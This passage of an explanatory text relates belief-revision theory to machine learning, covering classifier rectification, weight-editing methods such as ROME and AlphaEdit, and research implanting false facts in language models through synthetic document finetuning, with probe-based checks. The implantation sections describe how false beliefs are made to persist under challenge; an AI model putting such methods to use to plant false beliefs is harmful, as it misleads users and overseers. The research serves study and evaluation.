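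A later rule can also override an earlier one. Suppose the designer rectifies the parcel classifier with the battery ban, and the sales team then rectifies it with "approve every express parcel". The classifier will now approve express parcels with type L batteries. Applying both rules to the original classifier at once does not help either, because they contradict each other on those parcels and the classifier keeps its original answers for them. To keep the ban in force, the designer has to apply it again after each later change.

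For a single label, rectification gives the same answers as a rule layer that overrides the classifier whenever the rule determines the label. The theorem shows that this override is the only operation that meets the postulates. One practical advantage of building the override into the model is that a rectified decision tree can still be a decision tree, so software that explains or checks trees still works on it.

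### What rectification costs

To add a rule to a tree, a program finds the paths that are compatible with the rule's conditions but end in the wrong answer. It replaces the leaf of each path with a small tree that tests the remaining conditions. For example, if the path "on the clearance list" ends in "approve", the program replaces that leaf with the question "type L battery?", which leads to "refuse" for yes and "approve" for no. In a random forest, the program does this to every tree, so they all vote for the required answer.

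The general problem is much harder than the case with one label and no auxiliary variables, where a program can evaluate the rule twice, once with y true and once with y false. With forty labels there are over a trillion combinations, and the program has to find which labels have the same value in every combination the rule permits. Coste-Marquis and Marquis proved that, for every rectification operator, deciding whether the rectified classifier gives an input a certain label is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The result holds even if the original circuit stays below a fixed size, so the difficulty comes from the rule.

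The calculation becomes fast if the rule is in a suitable format, such as decomposable negation normal form, in which the parts joined by an "and" never share a variable. Compilers can translate ordinary rules into this form, though the translation can be far longer than the original.

Before changing the classifier, a designer might want to know how often it already obeys the rule. Computing the exact share of inputs on which it does is also hard in general, but fast for certain circuit formats. Coste-Marquis and Marquis suggest using this share to diagnose problems. If it is low overall, it may be better to clean the data and retrain. If it is low only among inputs with a particular feature, the training data may have wrong values for that feature.

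### Editing a classifier with examples

Experts often know that a certain case was decided wrongly without being able to state a rule. A classifier should perhaps treat similar cases differently too, but RE2 forbids that. Schwind and colleagues studied a looser operation, editing, for new examples that are certainly correct. Write φ for the set of inputs the classifier accepts, μ for the new examples it should accept, and φ ⋄ μ for the edited set. They propose four postulates:

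| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | μ ⊆ φ ⋄ μ | The edited classifier accepts every new example. |
| P2 | If μ ⊆ φ, then φ ⋄ μ = φ | If it already accepted them all, nothing changes. |
| P3 | If φ₁ = φ₂ and μ₁ = μ₂, then φ₁ ⋄ μ₁ = φ₂ ⋄ μ₂ | The way the formulas are written makes no difference. |
| P4 | If ψ ⊆ φ ⋄ μ, then φ ⋄ (μ ∪ ψ) = φ ⋄ μ | Adding examples that the edited classifier accepts anyway makes no difference. |

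In their example, another bank's applicant profiles record whether a person has a high income, owns their home, has no debts and has repaid an earlier loan. There are 16 possible profiles. The classifier accepts only the two with a high income, a home and no debts. Alice is certain that it should also accept Bob, who has no debts and has repaid a loan, and Cindy and Dan, who own their homes and have repaid loans. None of the three meets the other two criteria. Cindy and Dan share a profile, so the classifier has two new profiles to accept.

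All of the following edits satisfy the four postulates:

| Edit | Profiles accepted | Who is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic | 2 | only the two new profiles |
| Basic | 4 | the two old profiles and the two new ones |
| Min-generalization | 6 | anyone who has repaid a loan and either owns a home or has no debts |
| Hamming dilation | 14 | anyone with a high income, a home or no debts |
| Trivial | 16 | everyone |

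The basic edit adds the new examples, which is the same as rectifying the classifier with the rule "accept these profiles". Hamming dilation accepts every profile within a certain number of changes of an old one, using the smallest number that reaches all the new examples. Here that number is two, so it accepts 14 of the 16 profiles. Min-generalization accepts the profiles that lie between each new example and the nearest old one. It also drops one of the two old profiles, that of a debt-free homeowner with a high income who has not repaid an earlier loan.

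Like the AGM postulates, these leave a wide choice. They guarantee that Bob gets his loan, but they don't determine what his case implies for anyone else. A designer who edits by example has to choose how broadly each example applies, and with dilation a couple of examples can apply to nearly everyone.

A later edit can also reverse an earlier one. Suppose Alice adds that the bank should refuse Emir, who owns his home but has a low income, debts and no repaid loan. If the classifier first dilates to include Bob, Cindy and Dan, and then shrinks by the mirror-image method to exclude Emir, it accepts eight profiles and refuses all four people. Schwind and colleagues avoid this by processing the examples to accept and the examples to refuse in one step. For instance, the classifier can dilate and then remove only Emir's profile, which leaves 13 accepted profiles. The protected examples therefore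 have to stay on file so that each new edit can include them.

### Applications and scale

PyXAI, a library for explaining and correcting tree-based models, implements rectification. Its documentation page, *Rectification*, describes the method as a way to correct a model when its prediction conflicts with expert knowledge.

*Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds the rules itself. It searches the training data for rules with no exceptions, such as "everyone with a permanent job and an income over $50,000 got the loan", and makes as many as 100 of them binding on decision trees and random forests. The forests' predictions improved on 12 of 13 datasets, usually by a small amount. But a rule with no exceptions in the data may still be false, and rectification guarantees that the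 classifier follows it anyway. One of the datasets had only 146 examples with 249 features each, so many rules could fit it by chance.

Audemard and colleagues also tested rectification as an alternative to retraining in their 2026 experiments. Whenever the decision tree disagreed with the boosted tree on a test input, a program extracted a rule from the boosted tree and made it binding on the decision tree. This produced full agreement on all 13 test sets. Because the corrections were based on the test inputs themselves, the result confirms that rectification makes the rules binding but does not measure agreement on new inputs. Rectification can also make the tree much larger, as it did on the biodegradation data, where the median tree grew from 30 nodes to 57,826. In the worst case, a decision tree equivalent to a boosted tree is exponentially larger, whatever method produces it.

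All this work assumes that the rule is more reliable than the classifier. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* argues that this assumption suits a developer who is debugging a model, but not a deployed product with many users, where existing knowledge should usually take priority over a user's feedback. Accepting only part of a rule could introduce bias, for instance if the accepted part covers only an ethnic minority.

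The datasets in these experiments have at most a few thousand examples. Even Aravanis's *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, which describes training as repeated revision, covers only neural networks with binary inputs and outputs. In principle, size is not the main obstacle to rectification, because any neural network that runs on a digital computer can be written as a Boolean circuit, and adding an override for one output takes time proportional to the size of the circuit and the rule.

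Stating the rule is the harder problem. The parcel classifier has an input for the battery type and an output for the decision, so the ban can be written as a short formula. An image classifier receives pixels, and no short formula over pixels picks out a type L battery. A language model receives and produces text, and it can express the same mistaken belief in countless ways. A designer could still bind one output, such as the "approve" field on a booking form, if another system supplied the battery type.

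## Does editing a language model's weights revise its beliefs?

A language model has no short formula that a program could revise or rectify. Instead, researchers who edit its weights treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (type L batteries, are barred from, air freight). They adjust the weights until the model completes "Type L batteries are barred from" with the new object. This gives the designer the right answer to one question. An AGM revision would also have to change any beliefs that depend on the ban, and a sensible one would leave unrelated beliefs alone.

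### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. In each layer, the attention part adds information from earlier tokens to this vector. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It computes a vector k from the token's current state, multiplies k by a weight matrix W, and adds the result, v = Wk, to the token's vector.

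Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated this multiplication as a lookup, with k as a key and v as the value stored under it. They had first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors representing the subject to make the model less likely to answer "Seattle", and then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time. Across 1,000 statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

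Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes one new key and value into one of those layers. The key k₁ stands for the subject, and ROME computes it by averaging the model's vectors at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. The value v₁ has to make the model produce the new object. ROME finds it by optimization, with a second term that discourages changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a". It then looks for a matrix Ŵ that returns v₁ for k₁ and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible:

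minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk₁ = v₁

Here K and V collect the other keys and values. The problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The matrix C = KKᵀ records which directions the keys usually point in, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The formula also predicts the side effects. For any other key k, the edit moves the stored value by the intended change, v₁ − Wk₁, multiplied by

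(k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

This number measures how much k overlaps with k₁, so the side effects of an edit depend on where the keys lie relative to each other. If the key for "type M batteries" is close to the key for "type L batteries", an edit that bars one type will tend to bar the other.

### Protecting old facts by projection

ROME limits the total disturbance but promises nothing about any particular fact. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed a stricter rule, under which an update must have no effect at all on a chosen list of keys. With K₀ for the matrix of those keys and Δ for the update, the rule is:

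ΔK₀ = 0, so (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

The updates that satisfy it form the null space of K₀. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a projection matrix P, which removes every component that would affect the preserved keys, and chooses Δ to minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third limits damage to facts from earlier edits, whose keys are in Kₚ.

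Keys with only two numbers are enough to see the effect. Suppose we edit the value under (1, 0) and want to preserve the value under (0.6, 0.8). If we ignore C and the last two terms above, the two methods move the stored values by these shares of the intended change:

| Key | ROME | With the projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8), preserved | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0, 1), not on the list | 0 | −0.75 |

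The projection protects the listed key completely by changing the direction of the update, but the new update changes the layer's output for another key that ROME would not have affected. Such interference is much easier to avoid in a real layer, which has thousands of dimensions, but the guarantee still covers only the listed keys.

Fang and colleagues built their list from 100,000 random Wikipedia triples. A layer has far fewer dimensions than that, so in general no useful update would leave all those keys exactly unchanged. AlphaEdit therefore also allows changes in directions where the preserved keys have only very small components, defined as those with an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01. In practice the effect on preserved facts is small, though the proof assumes it is zero.

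Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B using CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements compiled by Meng and colleagues. The edited model assigned a higher probability to the new object than to the old one in 98.9% of cases. On questions about neighboring subjects, which the edits should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability 67.9% of the time, down from 89.5% before editing. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same numbers in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They point out that AlphaEdit's guarantee applies only to the sampled keys, and that it protects the wrong facts if the method misidentifies where the model represents the subject. They also found that AlphaEdit's advantage carries over unevenly to newer model families.

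### Does the protection follow logic?

Under entrenchment, protecting b and the rule also protects whatever they jointly imply. AlphaEdit's protection extends instead to weighted sums of the protected keys, because an update that has no effect on two keys has no effect on any weighted sum of them. Such a sum need not represent anything the two facts imply.

An edit to one sentence may not carry over to a logically equivalent one. Meng and colleagues report that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need two separate edits, because the model stores them under different subjects. An entrenchment ordering must rank equivalent sentences equally, but AlphaEdit could preserve one of these and overwrite the other.

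In the battery model, b belongs to the key for "type L batteries", while the flight permission, c, belongs to the key for "device A". If the list of preserved keys includes device A, the layer keeps returning the old permission after the ban. If the list omits device A, the permission may change, but only to the extent that the two keys overlap. Neither result depends on the rule connecting the battery, the ban and the permission. The model might still reach the right answer in its later layers or by writing out its reasoning, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

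The keys also group facts by subject. A language model processes text from left to right, so it computes the key for "device A" in "Device A may travel by" before it reaches "may travel by". The battery label and the flight permission therefore share a key. Preserving that key exactly would freeze everything the layer returns for device A, including the permission, which the designer may want to edit later. Parikh's relevance axiom instead divides subjects according to what the agent believes about them.

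A designer would also find it odd that the method protects random Wikipedia facts more strongly than the ban, once it has been inserted. The projection is a hard constraint that protects the Wikipedia facts, while a fact from an earlier edit is protected only by the last term of the formula, a penalty that the optimization can accept in order to reduce the other terms. The designer could add the ban's key to K₀ and recompute the projection, but Fang and colleagues compute the projection once and reuse it.

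### Matching the usual scores to the theory

Researchers usually judge an edit by four kinds of score, each of which resembles a condition from belief revision:

| Score | What it measures | Nearest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy, or reliability | the new answer to the edited question | Success |
| Paraphrase, or generalization | the new answer when the question has other words | Extensionality |
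| Locality, or specificity | old answers to unrelated questions | Relevance |
| Portability, or ripple effects | answers that should follow from the new fact | Closure |

Efficacy can be much weaker than Success. Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. A model passes if it gives "air freight" a probability of 2% and the old object 1%, even though it would almost always complete the sentence with something else.

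Paraphrase tests also match Extensionality only loosely. Extensionality compares two revisions, so testing it would mean editing two copies of the model with differently worded versions of the ban, then checking that all their answers agree. The usual test edits one copy and rewords the question. Strictly speaking, this checks an easy case of Closure, since equivalent sentences follow from each other.

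Tests of locality differ in how they choose the unrelated questions. zsRE, a common set of test questions, uses random ones. Meng and colleagues found that these hardly detect any damage, because edits mostly spill over onto similar subjects. For CounterFact, they therefore use questions about similar subjects. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

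A wrong answer on a ripple test breaks Closure only if the model still believes the other premises. Suppose the battery model outputs that device A may fly after learning of the ban. It may have failed to draw the conclusion. It may instead have stopped believing the label or the rule, which AGM permits. To find out which happened, a tester has to ask about the label and the rule again after the edit.

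None of the four scores tests Consistency. CounterFact includes a score called consistency, but it measures how closely the model's text resembles reference texts about things that have the new property. A model could score well while asserting both the old fact and the new one.

The scores and the postulates also both fail to catch facts that a model makes up after an edit. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that edited models make up plausible facts in this way. Inclusion does not rule out such additions when the input contradicts an old belief, as it did here.

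### Right answers that do not hold up

Published efficacy scores are often close to 100%, but they depend heavily on how researchers run the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to insert correct answers to questions that Llama-2-7B had answered wrongly, then tested the model as one would test any question-answering system. On average it answered 38.5% correctly, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%. Two methods that add separate memory modules, GRACE and WISE, lowered the average by scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. The other four averaged 52%.

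Much of the difference came from two practices in earlier tests. One is teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token, so a model tested on "Horacio Coppola" is given "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola". The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. ROME's edits to Llama-3-8B were right 95.4% of the time with this cut-off, but only 47.8% of the time when the output continued until the model ended it. One edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The earlier tests would count this as a success, but a model that holds a belief should be able to state it without then contradicting it.

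Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edits respond to the word "not". They edited models with a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", or with its negation, and then asked the model to complete either the plain sentence or the negated one. The table gives how often Llama-3-8B answered "English", or whatever the target word was, after AlphaEdit's edits on a version of CounterFact:

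| Inserted statement | Completing "… is" | Completing "… is not" |
|---|---|---|
| "… is English" | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| "… is not English" | 83.0% | 96.0% |

The lower left cell is the strongest evidence against the idea that an edit revises beliefs. After an edit stating that a claim was false, the model output that claim as true 83% of the time. Success and Consistency together require revisions by p and by ¬p to have opposite results, but here the results are nearly the same. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit links the subject to the target word largely regardless of the words in between.

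The effect varies by dataset. On Wiki-Counterfact, the same model and method gave the target word for only 4.2% of negated questions after a positive edit, but still gave it for 36.2% of plain questions after a negated edit. A separate test also supports the researchers' suspicion. On the CounterFact version, AlphaEdit got Qwen2.5-7B to produce the new answer in 86.0% of cases, but when the model had to judge the same facts as true or false statements, it was right only 31.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

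These results mean that a designer learns almost nothing from asking an edited model to complete "Type L batteries are barred from". The designer should also have the model complete "Type L batteries are not barred from" and judge whether the statement of the ban is true.

### Ripple effects

RippleEdits, a benchmark that Roi Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests what an edit does to related facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists its six criteria. Four of them concern what should follow from the edit:

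- Logical generalization: facts that follow from the meaning of the relation. If Ann becomes Ben's sister, Ben has a sibling called Ann.
- Compositionality, in two versions: facts that follow when one combines the edit with another fact, as the ban combines with the battery label.
- Subject aliasing: the same fact about the subject under another name.

Preservation and relation specificity test whether other facts about the subject stay the same. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), weight-editing methods scored below 50% on the original benchmark. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, and larger models did better than small ones.

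Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both sides at once on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. For each edit they compared the related facts that should change with those that should stay:

| Method | Should change, and did | Should stay, but changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
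| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

AlphaEdit, the method with the preservation guarantee, disturbed more neighboring facts than any of the five methods tested. Its random list of preserved facts is unlikely to include a given edit's neighbors, and facts about the edited subject share its key anyway. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, did better on both counts but still disturbed more than half of them.

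Huang and colleagues also found that neighboring facts that should have stayed the same were more likely to change when their keys were close to the edited key. Facts that should have changed did better when their keys were moderately close, but worse when their keys were too close and their new answers differed from the edited one. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the keys at random, but they fit the overlap formula for ROME. The formula predicts that a fact with a key close to the edited key will change with the edit, whether or not it logically should.

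Huang and colleagues plan the new values for the edited fact and its dependents jointly, with heavier penalties near preserved keys. Their method abandons an edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers. This resembles the refusals in credibility-limited revision, except that the method refuses for technical reasons, regardless of whether the input is credible.

Two other studies measured how far the damage spreads. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that edits can disturb facts well outside the intended subject area, and that overlap between the model's internal representations of two facts helps predict which facts will be affected. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge and so is closer to contraction. They used eight methods to remove knowledge about dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B, then asked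 over 350,000 questions at various distances from that topic. Accuracy fell most on questions near the topic and less on those further away. The pattern was almost the same in three other models, so it seems to come from the method of removal. This gradual decline differs from the sharp boundary that Parikh's axiom draws between subjects.

Benchmarks of this kind also need rules for which facts follow from an edit. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) used a program to extract rules from a database of facts, and found that edited models scored up to 24% lower on the supposed consequences than on the edited facts. But in one of their examples, if the actress Valerie Hobson becomes Australian, her husband should too. Spouses often share a citizenship, but Closure does not require that inference. The models were all versions of GPT-2,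 the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and they did poorly even on the edited facts.

### An ideal agent as the standard

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built an artificial world in which they could calculate the consequences of an edit instead of guessing them. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and grouped ten relations into five pairs, so that a fact about one relation changed the probability of facts about the other. For example, a person's place of education affected their probable occupation. From these facts they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences. The sentences were noisy, so of ten sentences about someone's education, at least six named the true school and the others could name a different one. The text also included sentences that called other sentences true or false, or that combined or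 negated them using "and", "or" and "not".

They trained from scratch a language model with 83 million parameters on this text, and it memorized over 90% of the facts. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model, an ideal agent that assigns probabilities by counting. Suppose there are three possible schools, and the text places Grace at school X eight times, at Y twice and at Z never. The agent adds one to each count, which gives probabilities of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13.

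An edit to "Grace went to Z" counts as however many new sentences it takes to bring the probability of Z to 95%, in this case 227. The agent then works out the consequences by averaging over the schools:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

If 70% of Z's students and 10% of other students become politicians, the probability that Grace is a politician rises from 15% to 67%. The language model should change its answer too.

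Hase and colleagues tested this on 5,000 cases. Their editing method made a rank-one change to the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, but found it by 40 steps of ordinary training. In the cases where the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model agreed with the ideal agent this often:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
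| The dependent fact about the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The edited relation for another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The fall from 0.97 to 0.01 occurred because the edit changed which answer was correct, and the model almost never gave the new one. In one case, an edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer did not change accordingly. By the usual scores, this would be an excellent edit, with perfect efficacy and almost no effect on other subjects. We would expect this result from the base {a, ¬b, c}, in which the ban is added but device A still ships by air.

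Across all 5,000 cases, including those where the dependent answer should have stayed the same, accuracy on the dependent fact fell from 0.93 to 0.76. When the edit corrected something the model had failed to learn in training, accuracy fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. That is reassuring for corrections that agree with the model's other beliefs, but the battery ban does not agree with them.

Hase and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent. The probability it gives a school as the completion of a sentence should equal the probability that it labels the completed sentence true. The average gap between the two was 0.40 before editing and 0.52 after. Liu and colleagues found similar true-or-false failures in larger models. Errors with "and", "or" and "not" stayed about the same, because the model had memorized such sentences without learning what the connectives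 mean.

The model's small size limits what one can conclude from these results. Hase and colleagues say that it lacks basic logical skills and that a larger one might do better, and they tried only one editing method. Their ideal agent is also a demanding standard. It predicts a person's occupation from their university alone, however often the text has stated the occupation, because that is how they set up their artificial world. A model that had seen ten sentences about Grace's career could reasonably give them more weight than a change of university.

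The results on models of six to eight billion parameters are less extreme. In Huang and colleagues' tests, dependent facts changed about 60 to 70% of the time, but the models also failed to preserve facts that should have stayed the same. Some of the trouble may lie in the models' reasoning, whether a new fact comes from a weight edit or from the prompt. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, put correct new facts into the prompts of eight models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that this sometimes made their answers to multi-step questions worse than giving them no new facts.

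### What would a correct edit do?

Outside an artificial world, it is often unclear what an edited model should believe. Hase and colleagues give several reasons, most of which are old problems in belief revision.

The right response to new information depends on background beliefs. The raven paradox is an example. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple would seem to be evidence about ravens. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. The apple settles the question if it is the last object in the world you have not inspected and all the ravens you have seen were black, but it is almost no evidence if billions of objects remain. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. Likewise, a battery model that gives up the label when it learns of the ban may be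 reasoning well from a belief that labels are unreliable, though a tester who scores only the final answer would count this as an error.

New information can also leave many possible worlds open. If a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Negations have the same effect. Learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't settle where he or she lives now. AGM can handle this, because an agent whose most plausible worlds tie just believes that one of them is actual. A benchmark with one correct object for each question cannot credit that belief. A designer who knows which world is right should include it in the edit, just as Dalal's method needs b and the rule as a single input.

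Another difficulty comes from wanting models to accept any correction, which Hase and colleagues call complete corrigibility. To test whether an editing method can overturn a model's deepest beliefs, researchers would have to try changing some of them. But if they insert the statement that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the model should also conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and that NASA lied about it. Nobody can list the correct consequences of such an edit, so researchers cannot score the hardest tests of an editing method.

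Edits also come without context. A person told that the Space Needle is in London will consider who said so, and perhaps ask whether they mean a replica. The editing method receives only a prompt and a target word, so it cannot distinguish a regulator's announcement from a customer's joke. Standard datasets do not record this difference.

This matters most for a protected fact, because the designer wants the model to accept b from the regulator and to refuse ¬b from a customer. Hase and colleagues point out that tests of editing do not separate cases where a model should defer from cases where it should resist. Credibility-limited revision separates them by screening inputs before the agent revises. A weight edit bypasses this screening because it changes the model without giving it a claim to assess. Anyone who can change the weights can remove the ban with the same procedure that inserted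 it. As with the premises in Doyle's system, protection against such edits depends on who has access.

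## How firmly do language models hold an implanted fact?

Testers have to estimate a network's entrenchment ordering because nobody can read it off the weights. They can do this by putting a statement under increasing pressure and noting when the model abandons it. Most of this work uses implanted facts, usually false statements that researchers make a model accept, because the researchers then know how the model acquired the belief. Much of the evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who implanted 24 facts by three methods and then tried to talk the models out of them.

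### Training on synthetic documents

The most successful of the three methods was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which continues a finished model's training on machine-written texts that take the fact for granted. Slocum and colleagues built on a pipeline that Rowan Wang and colleagues had published in April 2025. It works like this:

1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true. This settles questions that the bare fact leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, would a year still be as long?
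2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the fact, then think of specific documents of each type, then write them. Each runs to about 500 tokens.
3. Have a language model criticize and revise the documents.
4. Put the same short tag in front of every document, but don't train the model to produce the tag. The model then learns to bring up the fact mainly after the tag, and mentions it less often in unrelated conversations.
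5. Mix in an equal number of ordinary web texts and train the model to predict all of it.

The documents for one fact cost about $80. They have to be consistent with the universe context and state the fact clearly, but they don't have to look realistic. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but used the fact much less in indirect reasoning.

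SDF seems to involve very little of the screening that credibility-limited revision calls for. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could recognize the documents as false when asked, yet training on them implanted the more plausible facts about as well as training without the notice. It also made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. The models did not take in the facts, however, when trained on chats in which a standing instruction told the model to pretend the facts were true.

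### Twenty-four facts under pressure

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by how hard they expected them to be to implant:

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days. |
| Event before that date | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022. |
| Subtle falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane, which seals its cracks. |
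| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

The researchers implanted each fact separately in Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the best one. They also split each universe context into single-sentence claims and inserted those with the weight-editing method AlphaEdit.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout. For example, one of the subtle falsehoods was that traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios. When asked what a finance degree should teach, the prompted model and the SDF model both recommended neuroscience and cited the invented research behind the claim. The AlphaEdit model gave an ordinary answer that did not mention the claim.

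Prompted and SDF models behaved differently only when the implanted fact was challenged. When a system prompt warned the models that their training had included something false, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model still said that it had passed, 52% to 48%. In debates with a second model, SDF models often argued back and cited details from the universe context. More time to think did not help models reject implanted facts either. Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to 1,200 tokens about six implanted facts, and it changed its position in at most 10% of cases. In one case it noted that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

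Egregiously false facts were the exception. The model implanted with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This complicates measuring entrenchment, because a belief set either contains the law or does not, whereas the model's acceptance of it depended on the task.

### Arguments and evidence

A detailed document changed the models' beliefs much more than an argument did. When Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a simulated web search that returned a full account of the true facts, belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. For most kinds of fact, the original model gave up its correct beliefs about as readily when the search supported the false version, so the drop does not show that implanted facts are generally held less firmly than ordinary knowledge.

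The apparent source mattered here, although it had made no difference during training. The same information had the least effect in a system prompt and the most effect as a search result. Users' claims fell in between, and had more effect when they sounded more authoritative. So a shipping agent trained on documents about the battery ban might still believe in the ban after a customer calls it a myth, but stop believing in it after finding a fake repeal notice online.

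### Looking inside the model

A model could defend a fact without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They recorded this activity at the end of 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, and fitted a probe to distinguish the true ones from the false ones. They then applied the probe to the implanted facts, counting a success when it labelled the implanted version true and the original version false.

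Both prompting and SDF did well when measured with probes, except on the most egregious facts. However, prompted beliefs often collapsed in debate, so a probe reading of "true" when the model is unchallenged does not predict how it will behave under pressure.

In a second, stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 topics they had not altered. They trained probes on 59 of these topics to separate true from false, then tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts. When the facts were implanted with SDF, the probes missed all the false events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it, but none of the subtle or egregious falsehoods.

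Including implanted true facts was a sensible precaution, because otherwise the probe could succeed just by detecting synthetic training. Even so, the probe's ability to detect implanted false facts doesn't show that the model disbelieves them. The probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how "normal" a statement sounds, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does.

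*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the worry that a model trained this way might be playing a role or might hold the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues partly address the worry about role-play. They told a model without this training to pretend that a fact was true, and it did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinize its reasoning. When a false answer would have caused harm, it also dropped the subtle falsehoods and the earlier events far more often than the SDF model did. The worry about context is harder to dismiss, as the inverse cube law shows. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs, so the central problem is choosing what to measure.

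### Follow-up work in 2026

*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that models recalled implanted facts when asked but often ignored them in later tasks. A model trained on documents saying that EU regulators prefer defensive programming might not apply this when rewriting a TypeScript program. It helped to train on documents about that specific situation, such as one saying that EU compliance requires certain error checks in TypeScript services.

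Leaving out the tag also helped, as did leaving out the ordinary web texts in some experiments. But Slocum and colleagues had added both to stop models from bringing up the fact where it doesn't belong. A designer therefore has to balance the risk that a model fails to apply the battery ban when booking freight against the risk that it mentions the ban to a customer asking about opening hours.

SDF also needs a new training run for each new set of facts, which is inconvenient when regulations change often. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any statement placed inside a special tag in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it, and tested the model on facts it had never seen. An answer counted as belief only if the model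 acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

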